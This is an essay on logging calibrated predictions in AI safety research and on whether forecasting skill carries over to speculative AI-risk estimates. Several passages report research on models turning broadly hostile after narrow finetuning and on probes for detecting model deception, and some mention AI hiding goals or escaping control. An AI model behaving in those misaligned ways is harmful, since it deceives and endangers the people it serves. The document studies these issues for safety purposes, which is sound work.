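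The 48 questions protected the study against a lucky choice of questions. Owain Evans, who supervised the work, used a separate survey to find out whether anyone had expected the result, since the 48 questions couldn't show that.

### A record for one experiment

An expectation is most useful if it covers every result the experiment might show and what the researcher would do in each case. Suppose a team has a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, and it detects deception well in English conversations. One researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that the probe has learned to recognise deception itself. Otherwise, it has probably learned phrases that are common in deceptive English. Before testing the probe on French conversations, the researcher fills in this table.

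| Accuracy in French | Chance if the idea is right | Chance if it is wrong | Overall credence | Credence in the idea afterwards | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 55% | 5% | 25% | 88% | Try a larger model |
| 70% to just under 90% | 25% | 50% | 40% | 25% | Retrain on several languages |
| Under 70% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 16% | Drop the probe |
| No usable result | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% | Fix the fault and rerun |

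The researcher's overall credence in the first row's result is 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 5%, or 25%. Cases where the idea is right contribute 22 of those 25 points, so getting that result would raise the researcher's credence in the idea from 40% to 22/25, or 88%. The last row is easy to forget, but it matters because code can have bugs and datasets can have wrong labels.

The researcher then locks the record by emailing it to a colleague, entering it on a logging site such as Fatebook or putting it in a public code repository. If the idea is confidential, they can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file containing the record. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash to check that the file hasn't changed.

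The probe is 74% accurate in French. The researcher had given that row 40%, so the log penalty is −ln 0.4, or 0.92, compared with 1.39 for someone who gave each row 25%. The researcher's credence in the idea falls to 25%, and they retrain the probe on several languages. Without the table, they might have decided that 74% was encouraging for a probe that had never been trained on French. For a ten-minute run, one line with one credence is enough.

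### Choosing which experiment to run

The same credences help a researcher who has time for only one of several experiments. In information theory, a result that someone expected with credence p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so surprising results carry more. For an experiment with two possible results, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose an experiment has two possible results and the researcher gives one of them a 95% probability. That result would provide only 0.07 bits of information and the other would provide 4.32, for an expected total of about 0.29 bits (0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.32). If the researcher considers the two results equally likely, the experiment provides 1 bit whatever happens, which is as much as about three and a half independent experiments of the first kind provide on average.

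These figures are accurate only if the researcher's credences are well calibrated. If results that a researcher expects at 95% happen only 80% of the time, those experiments actually provide about 0.72 bits on average. An overconfident researcher will therefore skip experiments that would have taught them a lot.

Bits also measure information about the result, which may have little to do with the question behind the experiment. A coin toss carries 1 bit even if it has no bearing on the question. The French experiment carries 1.86 bits about which row will match the result, but on average only 0.26 bits about whether the probe recognises deception itself.

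An unlikely result can still be worth testing for when a lot depends on it. Suppose a team thinks there is a 5% chance that its monitoring system misses a certain kind of attack. Testing for this takes one day. If the flaw exists, fixing it before deployment takes five days, while cleaning up afterwards takes 100. The one-day test therefore saves an average of 0.05 × 95 days, or almost five days, even though it provides only 0.29 bits of information on average. An experiment that provides a full bit saves no time if its result would not change anyone's plans, so the table should have a column for the next step.

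### The maze predictions

In early 2023 Alex Turner, a mentor in the MATS training programme, led a team studying a neural network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes. Another group had trained the network on mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Turner's team wanted to know where the mouse would go when the cheese was elsewhere, and why. Turner favoured "shard theory", which holds that training gives an agent several goals that become active in different situations.

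The team members recorded their predictions individually throughout the project. Before publishing, Turner (writing as TurnTrout) also invited readers to predict the findings. He said in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* that he wanted to reduce "self-delusion from hindsight bias". He promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive. He later said he had included some questions the team couldn't answer, so that the list would not reveal what the team had found.

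About ten days later, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reported the main results. The researchers looked at mazes where the mouse has to choose at some point between heading for the cheese and heading for the top-right corner. Their statistical model used four distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese, and it was right in 83.3% of new mazes. Always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese was right in 69.1%.

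Before the project began, Turner proposed testing whether the straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for path length. Standard reasoning about reward suggests that only path length should matter. As the team had predicted, straight-line distance did help predict the mouse's choice, though not in some analyses of a second set of 10,000 runs.

The team also expected the mouse to be less likely to go for the cheese if it had to choose far from the top-right corner. This prediction seemed to fail too, because the statistical model showed the opposite. A reader warned that the sign of an estimated effect can be misleading when the distances are correlated with each other. The team checked and concluded that the sign was probably a statistical artefact. Fixing the analysis in advance, as in formal pre-registration, would at least have settled whether to count this as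 a miss.

The team's most striking result was that changing just one of the tens of thousands of numbers inside the network could draw the mouse towards a chosen place nearby. There is no prediction to compare this with, because Turner, who had a hunch that it would work, tried it "in a fit of passion" before writing down a credence.

Turner did record credences about a related technique. The team measured how the network's internal activity differed with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted that difference from the network's activity while the mouse moved around. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. Early in the project, he estimated how well the same kind of arithmetic would work elsewhere, and revised his estimates twice in March.

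| Claim about the technique | Early credence | 4 March | 9 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works on agents that play Atari games | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| It does at least as well as a more complicated published method | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| It can quickly remove or change a language model's values without retraining | 60% | 35% | 65% |

Many researchers later worked on steering language models in this way. After Anthropic released a version of Claude steered to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, Turner wrote in a comment that he had been "extremely prescient" and cited the 60%.

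If the third claim counts as true, the Brier penalty at 60% is 0.16, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Whether the forecast was prescient depends on what other people would have predicted. A 10% forecast would have received a penalty of 0.81, but nobody recorded one. The date also matters, since Turner's credence on 4 March would have received a penalty of 0.42. Researchers who plan to take credit for a forecast should say beforehand which version counts.

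The readers' forecasts show how much scoring depends on the wording of the questions. Turner asked for the probability that the network had a single objective which it planned towards. Four readers gave 0.5%, 10%, 10% and 80%. The team concluded that it had no single goal, which gives the four an average Brier score of 0.165, nearly all of it from the 80% forecast. But the team was judging a question to which its own theory implied an answer. Other questions were about what the team "will conclude", and one reader wrote "conclude what you want" instead of giving a number. Another reader gave a 75% chance that the team would be unable to steer the mouse reliably to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes. Turner's off-the-cuff guess was that steering to nearby places worked about 50% of the time at the top left and 14% at the bottom right, which does not settle the forecast.

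One reader suggested that the team also write down what it would expect if each of its assumptions were false. Otherwise, the reader argued, people can explain away a failed prediction and keep the assumption they are most attached to. The French example includes two conditional columns for this reason. Turner and colleagues promised a post reviewing their predictions, but no scored review seems to have appeared.

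In *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, the organiser published the survey's questions about six days before releasing the results, so that readers could predict them. The survey had gone to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, of whom 44 replied. For each question, readers could enter their own probability and their guesses at the mean and median answers. Keeping these separate is sensible, because a guess about the mean can be scored within a week even if the reader's own probability cannot.

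### The emergent-misalignment survey

Before releasing the first paper on emergent misalignment in February 2025, Evans's group asked researchers who did not know its results to rate how surprising each finding on a long list of possible findings would be. The list mixed the group's real findings with other plausible experiments and results. Evans reported that the researchers found the real ones highly surprising overall, especially the models' mentions of Hitler and their hostility to humans.

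In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans called the group's poll "a little survey" and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the result. The group does not seem to have published how many people responded, how it chose them or what ratings they gave. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* says only that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had predicted this behaviour and that the research community generally found it surprising.

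Even so, the survey was useful when several people said online, within days, that the result was obvious. Evans could answer that researchers who hadn't seen the result didn't expect it. Peer reviewers disagreed about this too. One called the result "very surprising". Another described it in a first report as an unexpected effect, but argued in a second that it wasn't surprising, because earlier work had found a single direction in models' internal activity that controls whether they refuse requests. The team replied that failing to refuse a harmful request is different from giving a harmful answer to a harmless one. They had also tested models trained only to stop refusing, and those models behaved differently.

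Nobody can tell whether the second referee had a good theory or was influenced by hindsight, because the referee did not record a credence before seeing the paper. Opinions also shift after publication. A later study, *Training model to predict its own generalization*, lists emergent misalignment among the "less surprising" ways models generalise. People should find a result less surprising after seeing many examples of it, but this makes it harder to remember how it looked at first.

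The survey provides almost no evidence about whether safety researchers are calibrated. A rating of "highly surprising" might mean a probability of 1% to one person and 20% to another. The findings on the list were also closely related, so they amount to little more than one test. Most importantly, people heard about this survey because the result was striking. If perfectly calibrated researchers give a 5% chance to each of 100 possible findings, about five will turn out to be true. If only those five get attention, the researchers will seem wrong every time.

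A better version would ask for a credence on every experiment the group had run, including the dull ones, and publish all the answers. Training on secure code did not make the model hostile, nor did training on flawed code that the user had requested for a computer security class. But training on sequences full of numbers with bad associations, such as 666, made it hostile. Someone who had confidently expected any odd training data to cause broad misbehaviour would have been right about the main result but wrong about the code requested for the security class.

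### Two failed predictions in 2026

In a smaller example from 2026, a researcher described on LessWrong a test of the theory that small language models internally represent a piece of information only if they need it to predict what comes next. For two of the study's seven subjects, the researcher put numerical predictions in a public code repository before training the models, so outsiders can check them.

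The first test, recorded on 27 May, used paths through mazes. Predicting the next step requires the current position and the goal but not the starting square, so the theory implied that a probe should not be able to find the starting square late in the path. The researcher wrote that the probe would be at most 0.10 more accurate on a trained model than on an untrained one, but the difference was 0.152.

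The researcher then weakened the theory by allowing that models also copy some early information forward whether they need it or not. On 31 May, the researcher recorded two predictions from the revised theory about sequences of requests to a NASA website. The first was that the probe would be able to recover the size of the first response, which the model could copy. The second was that the probe would not be able to recover a running count of large responses, which the model would have to compute. The first prediction succeeded, with a difference of 0.168. The second failed, with a difference of 0.29, or 0.22 after correcting for position in the sequence.

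Because the thresholds were public, the researcher couldn't treat 0.152 as close enough to zero. Readers can also use the record to check the researcher's summary. The researcher counted the idea about copying as passing two out of two tests, but had invented it to explain the maze result, so only the website prediction tested it.

The dates are not fully reliable, because whoever commits a change to a repository can set its date. The best evidence of when a prediction was written is a copy that someone else received at the time. The predictions had thresholds but no credences, so they test the theory but not the researcher's calibration. The post gives a 40% chance that the idea about copying will survive the next serious attempt to refute it, but the researcher stated this after seeing the results.

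### Objections to writing expectations down

Much safety research is exploratory, and researchers may have no hypothesis to register at the start. Researchers found emergent misalignment this way. Jan Betley, one of the lead researchers, explained that the team had trained the insecure-code models for an earlier project about whether models can describe their own behaviour. The models gave themselves low scores for alignment with human values, so the team checked whether they really were misaligned. The team could not have planned that check at the start, but after seeing the low scores, each member could have taken ten seconds to write down the chance that the models would misbehave.

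The objection is more serious for researchers who run many quick experiments, as Turner's team did. Stopping to record a credence before every run would be annoying, and people will forget when they are excited, which is when a record would be most interesting. As a compromise, researchers can choose some runs at random and record a credence only for those. Choosing at random also stops them from recording only the runs they feel sure about.

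Researchers who have stated an expectation may also see what they expect. Turner and colleagues expected the mouse to have two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the top-right corner, so they dismissed mazes where it did something else as exceptions. They only later realised that its goals were more complicated. They would probably have had the same expectation without writing it down, and an unwritten expectation is harder to notice and correct. But a public forecast does give researchers another reason to want to be right. A colleague who hasn't seen the credences can settle the unclear cases. Turner tried to reduce the pressure by telling readers that he wouldn't judge a wrong prediction more harshly than no prediction.

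The hardest problem to solve is that interesting misses are more likely to be published. Researchers probably won't write a post about twenty routine experiments that went roughly as expected, but they may write one about two failed predictions because people will read it. They can help by committing to report before they know the result, and by stating how many predictions they recorded beforehand as well as how many they discuss. Selective publication matters less to someone checking their own calibration, because a private log can include every dull result. But it makes published cases a poor basis for estimating how well calibrated safety researchers are as a group.

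## The argument that calibration carries over to speculative claims

Suppose a safety researcher has logged several hundred forecasts about experiments, papers and product releases, and is well calibrated on them. The researcher also puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%. Nobody can score that estimate yet, although it may have shaped the researcher's whole career. The log is a reason to trust the 10% only if calibration transfers from one kind of question to another.

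### Three claims about transfer

People who believe calibration transfers to speculative claims may mean any of three things. The practice claim is that working on checkable questions makes people less overconfident about other things too. The weight claim is that a good record on checkable questions shows whose speculative credences deserve more weight. The face-value claim, which is much stronger, is that if a calibrated person gives something speculative a 10% chance, other people can simply adopt that number.

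Someone can accept the practice claim and reject the other two. Two researchers might disagree about whether advanced AI systems will hide their goals from their developers, with one giving this a 95% chance and the other 5%. Both take a calibration course, decide they are generally overconfident, and move to 85% and 15%. Their average Brier score on this question falls from 0.45 to 0.37, whichever of them is right. The course has helped, but it gives an onlooker no reason to believe one of them over the other.

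The weight claim could also be true without the face-value claim. If one forecaster overstates a risk by a factor of three and another by a factor of ten, people should give more weight to the first forecaster, but they still should not take that forecaster's estimate at face value.

### The premises and the case for them

The argument for transfer has three premises. The first is that a good record reflects a general habit of matching confidence to evidence, and not just familiarity with the questions. The second is that the same habit operates on speculative claims. The third is that this habit corrects the main errors people make about speculative claims. The practice claim requires only some truth in each premise. The face-value claim requires the third to be almost completely true, because any error the habit doesn't correct will remain in the stated probability.

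Luke Muehlhauser's LessWrong post *Overconfident Pessimism* (2012) argued that calibration training in any domain seems to reduce overconfidence in general, because people experience how often they are wrong. A reader asked how anyone could know that this helps with long-term predictions. The reply admitted that nobody could know it with much confidence, and cited no study of such transfer. It argued that most people are wildly overconfident, that training lowers their confidence, and that they are unlikely to become as underconfident as they were overconfident, so training should help on balance.

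The Brier score supports this reasoning, because the avoidable part of the expected penalty is the squared gap between a person's credence and how often such events happen. Suppose a course teaches everyone who would have said 90% to say 75%. If someone's 90% claims come true only 60% of the time, their avoidable penalty falls from 0.09 to 0.0225. For someone who was already calibrated, it rises from zero to 0.0225. The gain is three times the loss, so the course helps on average if more than a quarter of those who take it are overconfident by that much.

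Another comment on the post suggested that calibration might transfer because training helps people make honest use of whatever evidence they already have. If so, the quality of the evidence matters more than the time until a question resolves, and practice on short-term questions people know very little about should help with long-term questions they also know very little about. Researchers would then learn more from practising on questions that leave them unsure than on easy ones.

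Overconfidence is one of the errors people make about future technology. Muehlhauser quotes Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years but flew two years later. Muehlhauser had also met scientists who agreed that the future was very hard to predict, but then said confidently that a particular technology was more than 50 years away. As he points out, people who know little about when something will happen should widen their range of dates in both directions, and interval exercises teach this directly.

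### Is there a general habit?

Calibration training could improve two skills. People may get better at judging how much evidence they have, which would probably help on any subject. Or they may only learn which number goes with a feeling of being nearly sure, and that number could vary by subject. A researcher who feels nearly sure might be right 90% of the time about their own code and 60% of the time about other companies' plans. A prediction log that is mostly about code will not teach them the second figure.

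Short-term practice might even teach the wrong habit. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Nuño Sempere lists reasons why good short-term forecasters may be a poor fit for long-term questions. Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, the forecasting team that tested Fatebook. He says that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a useful rule for short-term questions but may be a bad one for long-term ones. For example, if a drastic change has a 5% chance of happening each year, "not this year" is a safe forecast every January, but the change has a 64% chance of happening within 20 years. This kind of mistake may be hard to notice because forecasters can see that an intuition works without knowing where it came from. Sempere also thinks forecasters may have adapted to a period of fairly slow technological change, much as startups adapted to low interest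 rates.

Forecasters also usually do only brief research before each answer, because forecasting sites have often rewarded people for answering many questions and pay little or nothing. This habit may not suit speculative questions. Half an hour of research is sensible for a question about next month's election, but someone who spends that long on whether advanced AI will escape human control may not even reach the main arguments.

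If good forecasters shared a general habit that worked on speculative claims, one might expect them to agree about those claims more than other people do. Sempere reports that his own team expected AI to cause large technological changes, while the superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute recruited for a study of existential risk were more sceptical. (Existential risks are risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) Both groups included people with strong forecasting records. Their disagreement suggests that something other than a general habit strongly influences their answers, though it doesn't rule out such a habit.

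### Can the habit work without good evidence?

In a discussion under the Effective Altruism Forum post *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, one reader doubted that people who are good at predicting whether the EU will pass an AI act within a year are also good at judging whether a hypothetical future AI would defeat humanity in a war. The reader suggested that forecasters do well on questions like the first because they aren't very hard and give fairly quick feedback. The person who replied called the amount of transfer "an open empirical question", but added that nobody has a strong theory of how the skill would carry over, and thought this counted heavily against deferring to Metaculus forecasts about when advanced AI will arrive.

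The lack of a theory is a good reason to give those forecasts less weight, though perhaps not to ignore them. People used weather forecasters' records to decide whom to trust long before anyone could explain the forecasters' judgement in detail. But they could see that the records predicted later success at the same task, and nobody can yet see whether a forecaster's record predicts success at forecasting a war with an AI.

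In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in more detail that speculative credences have too little support. They say that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability. One is to point to how often similar events have happened. Insurers do this for car accidents, and their estimates vary by perhaps 20% depending on which drivers they compare. Another is to derive the probability from a theory. Astronomers combine the two for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use physics to extrapolate to the large ones that nobody has seen.

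Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither method works for human extinction caused by AI. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. More data on existing AI systems would not help much either. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* explains that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but the estimate would describe current technology rather than the future systems people worry about.

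That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guessing. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, nobody would start preparing. Narayanan and Kapoor see forecasts of AI extinction as similar, because extinction is so unlike anything forecasters have been scored on.

The comparison with aliens is a little unfair, because forecasters give reasons for their credences about AI that other people can inspect. Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, also points out that many important risks lack an obvious set of similar events. Her *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) describes a Metaculus question about whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published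 an article saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February.

The Ukraine forecast is only one question, and forecasters could compare it with many past invasions. But it shows that forecasters can sometimes make useful predictions without a clean base rate, so the lack of one isn't enough to prove Narayanan and Kapoor's case. The more important difference is that the Ukraine forecasters had weekly news about troop movements, while someone estimating the chance of extinction by 2100 has much less evidence of that kind.

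Vague terms cause a separate problem. Misha Yagudin, a colleague of Sempere's, knew of at least five definitions of "human-level" artificial general intelligence (AGI). Making a definition precise can also change what is being forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, as measured by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. More than 1,300 forecasters had given a combined probability of 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that forecast, but thought the definition was so watered down that the answer hardly mattered for policy.

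Some questions would give misleading feedback even if people agreed on the terms. Sempere notes that a forecast of high risk may lead people to reduce the risk. If no catastrophe follows, the forecaster may have been wrong or helped prevent it. Asking what would happen if nobody took precautions avoids this problem, but nobody can resolve that question once people have taken them.

The lack of a base rate also weakens the argument that training helps by making people less confident. On a trivia question with two possible answers, being less confident means moving towards 50%. Someone who gives AI extinction a 1% chance won't learn from a calibration course which way to move. They could move up towards 50%, or they could decide that their theory of how AI might cause extinction deserves less confidence and move down.

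### Does the habit correct the errors that matter?

Even an honest and careful person can't assign a credence to a possibility they haven't thought of. Sempere suspects that in AI the true hypothesis is often one people haven't considered. He says that observers generally, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, failed to foresee the rise of large language models. Someone who had divided 100% among other routes to advanced AI could not have fixed the omission by making each credence more accurate.

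Calibration training may help here in a limited way. If a researcher's log shows that one experiment in ten has a result they hadn't considered, they can reserve 10% for "something else", like the row for unusable results in the French probe example. But they also need to know how likely a catastrophe is if "something else" happens, and they can't learn that from the log. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, the person who called transfer an open question worried that people who focus on calibration undervalue coming up with new hypotheses.

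A wrong model can have an even larger effect on small credences. Suppose a researcher's model of AI development implies a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. The researcher thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, and that the risk would be 10% if it is. The overall risk is then 0.01 × 0.1 plus a negligible amount from the model itself, or about 0.1%, a thousand times the model's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the researcher's two estimates, which the model can't provide. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that anyone who takes this kind of uncertainty seriously will end up guessing. That seems right, but guessing is still better than stating one in a million as if the model were certain to be correct.

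Speculative claims also tend to combine several steps. For example, a catastrophe might require that companies build very capable systems, that these systems pursue goals nobody intended, and that people fail to stop them. If a claim has six such steps and a researcher gives each an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole claim has a 26% chance. If the right figure for each step is 70%, the whole claim should have a 12% chance, so an error of 10 points at each step more than doubles the final estimate.

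People can make the opposite error, sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy, by splitting a claim into many steps and giving each a modest probability, so that the total looks tiny whatever the claim is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* splits the case for AI catastrophe into a series of premises, accepted in a discussion of the report that this was a legitimate worry. He replied that leaving a claim whole may hide how many things have to be true, and added an appendix with fewer premises as a partial check. Ordinary calibration practice may do little to correct either error, because it mostly involves single events. The later steps in a multi-step argument are also conditional on earlier ones that have never happened, so nobody has feedback on them.

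Individual practice might also fail to correct errors that come from shared beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to become safety researchers or forecasters, and that stating a high chance of doom has become a way to signal commitment to the cause. Election forecasters with a shared bias would find out after a few elections, but people forecasting extinction would not. Similar pressures may push people in AI companies towards low estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that people might have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set these aside because they think those who want governments to restrict AI bear the burden of proof.

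Finally, *What is calibration?*, another LessWrong post, notes that sorting claims into an "80% likely" group works well when the claims are independent. Errors about advanced AI would probably be correlated. A researcher may have fifty speculative credences, but most of them could depend on a few unknowns, such as how fast AI improves and whether current safety methods work on much more capable systems. A mistake about one of these would make dozens of credences wrong in the same direction. Even a person whose calibration carried over perfectly could therefore be wrong about most of them.

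### How much weight does a record deserve?

Hickman defends a version of the weight claim. She argues that if someone is consistently surprised by how fast AI progresses, people should be less willing to trust them when they dismiss AI as hype. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that skill in predicting when AI systems will reach certain benchmarks is evidence of skill in predicting when they will reach later ones. They disagree with her about whether someone who foresees the benchmarks also knows more about what happens when AI systems become powerful enough to be dangerous.

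A person's record of forecasting AI progress should be some evidence of how well they forecast AI catastrophe, because a forecast of catastrophe by 2070 depends partly on how capable AI will be by then. But it depends at least as much on whether people can control AI, and a forecaster who predicted every benchmark score correctly might know nothing about control.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, in practice, one can't tell from forecasters' records who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. To have a 95% chance of seeing F outscore G, one would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score.

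However, they assume that F and G forecast different events, so luck matters far more than the tiny difference between them. If F and G forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 events would be enough with either score. Only about 1,000 of those would have a true probability below 1%, and someone who suspected G of exaggerating could look at those alone. That is still more than almost any individual will ever record, though a large tournament might manage it. The comparison would also only show how F and G handle ordinary rare events. A person might be right about the chance of a coup in a stable country and still exaggerate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

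The value of a good record depends on how strongly skill on checkable questions correlates with skill on speculative ones. If both skills are roughly normally distributed and the correlation is 0.5, someone who is two standard deviations better than average on checkable questions has an 88% chance of being better than average on speculative ones. If the correlation is 0.2, the chance is 66%, and if it is zero, the record is useless for this purpose. Nobody can measure the correlation for questions about extinction, and studies of other questions can only suggest a plausible range.

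Sempere describes a "Faustian bargain" for people who want to use such records anyway. They write short-term and long-term questions about AI, wait for the short-term ones to resolve, and then give more weight to the long-term forecasts of whoever did best. He thinks some people might reasonably accept this if their other ways of thinking about AI are bad enough. This comparison with the alternatives is probably the best defence of the weight claim. People who ignore forecasting records still have to decide whom to listen to, and they may rely on fame, eloquence or seniority, which have no proven connection with accuracy about advanced AI either.

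The face-value claim is much harder to defend, because people with excellent records give very different answers, and a good record alone can't settle whose answer to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median superforecaster gave AI extinction by 2100 a 0.38% chance. A quarter of the superforecasters gave it 1% or more, and another quarter gave it close to zero. Calibrated people can give different credences if one knows more than the other, but these forecasters had spent months exchanging arguments, so differences in information are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

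### Declining to give a number

Some people respond to these problems by refusing to state a credence, which doesn't remove the uncertainty from their decisions. Suppose a company can delay a new model at a cost of $10 million, and the delay would prevent a failure that would cost $500 million. Releasing on time is cheaper only if the chance of that failure is below 2%. A manager who releases on time and says the probability is unknowable has made the same choice as someone who thinks it is 1%, but colleagues can't see the assumption or argue with it.

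Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to this kind of private use. They argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of numbers that nobody can justify to the public. They recommend policies that would be helpful across a range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. Where such policies exist, people who disagree about the number can still agree on what to do. A reader of their essay asked whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high, which is a harder requirement to meet. A reporting rule might be enough for a risk of 0.01% and far too little for a risk of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk is itself speculative.

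Words are not a safe alternative to numbers. Hickman observes that calling a risk "negligible" is a forecast too, but people interpret such words very differently. Numbers also make inconsistencies easier to spot, as her own example happens to show. She imagines a person who gives AI catastrophe a one-in-a-million chance and a major AI-assisted cyberattack a 1% chance, and who would raise the first figure to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the person's stated credence. Nobody could have spotted the mistake if the person had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worrying".

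But a single probability can also hide ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the example of a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. If they assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability of rolling a star is one in three. But they can be sure of a star on only one side in six, and there could be stars on as many as four. Lohn calls the one in six "belief" and the four in six "plausibility", and the gap between them represents ignorance.

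On Lohn's account, a 25% estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI could come from someone with strong evidence, which they split 25 to 75 for and against. It could also come from someone with almost no evidence, who assigns 0.1% to certainty of catastrophe, 0.3% to certainty of no catastrophe, and 99.6% to ignorance. Both might be perfectly calibrated on checkable questions, and they might reasonably make the same choice if they had to decide immediately. But the second person should expect to change their mind a lot as evidence comes in, and so has more to gain from waiting or paying for research. Researchers who state a speculative credence could therefore also say how much they expect it to change in the next few years.

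### Three forecasters

Superforecasters who are new to AI have the strongest claim to calibration as a general habit, since their record covers many subjects, but they lack knowledge of the field and perhaps the right hypotheses. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) discusses the reviews of his report that Good Judgment, a forecasting company, requested from superforecasters. Their credences implied a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, compared with 5% in his original report. He moved only slightly towards them, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers on long-term questions, where their record was less proven.

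Carlsmith's response is consistent with the weight claim as long as he would have moved less for people without such records. He also had good reason not to take the 1% at face value. In the same exercise, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. This doesn't contradict the 1%, since the dates and definitions differ, but quoting only the 1% would be misleading about what the superforecasters thought. Superforecasters would be most useful on parts of the question that resemble their usual work, such as whether governments will pass a certain law or how quickly companies will build data centres.

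An alignment researcher with deep knowledge and a poor prediction record is almost the reverse. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* discusses a real example. It acknowledges that Eliezer Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk more than anyone else and had developed many of the early arguments, but argues that he had made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. Its author later wrote that, in a second version, they would either defend their conclusion about deference more fully or leave it out.

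A poor log matters less if the problem is calibration rather than discrimination. If a researcher is overconfident but their 90% claims still come true more often than their 50% claims, other people could keep the ranking and use less extreme numbers. If the two groups come true equally often, the ranking is no use either. In both cases, the researcher may still have noticed a danger that nobody else had thought of. Colleagues should examine that idea on its merits, because a missing hypothesis is one of the errors a well-calibrated outsider is least likely to correct.

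We have the least reason to trust a forecaster on speculative questions if they score well by staying near base rates, even though their forecasting record may look better than the alignment researcher's. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic or similar catastrophe each year. There is a 67% chance that nothing happens over 20 years, in which case a forecaster who said 0% every year has a better Brier score than one who said 2%. Sempere writes that the 2% forecaster will still have the poorer record when the catastrophe comes, but their record is poorer only until the catastrophe happens. If it happens in the fiftieth year, the total penalties are 1.00 for the 0% forecaster and 0.98 for the other. The log score penalizes the 0% forecaster much more, but only after the catastrophe.

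No AI system has ever caused a global catastrophe, so someone who relies on past frequencies will estimate the risk as near zero whether it is tiny or large. Despite their good calibration record, their estimate therefore adds almost no information beyond the fact that no such catastrophe has happened yet.

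## Evidence on whether calibration carries over

Nobody can test directly whether calibration carries over to claims about AI catastrophe until those claims resolve. Researchers have instead tested whether it carries over from one subject to another, and from questions that resolve in weeks to questions that take years. If calibration often fails to carry over between these more similar kinds of question, it probably won't carry over to claims about AI catastrophe. Almost all the evidence comes from students, volunteers and hobby forecasters, and very little comes from AI safety researchers.

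### From one subject to another

In the classic training study, *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained 24 people. In each session, participants answered 200 general-knowledge questions, gave a credence for each answer and then received detailed feedback on their calibration. Some had 11 sessions and others three.

Participants improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then tested them on other probability tasks. The training helped modestly on several related ones and not at all on two others. About a third of the participants had used probabilities well on some tasks before any training.

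This suggests that a safety researcher would benefit from one long quiz with feedback but gain little from ten more, and that improvements in calibration don't transfer reliably to other tasks. The tasks studied were all probability exercises in the same laboratory, and they resembled each other far more than a quiz resembles a judgement about whether people will lose control of AI.

Later studies also found some transfer, but not much. *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) tested 54 students and recent graduates of a petroleum school. Everyone gave 80% intervals for general-knowledge quantities. One of two groups then received a document showing how overconfident they had been and how to correct it. Both groups took a second general-knowledge test and then a test on petroleum engineering.

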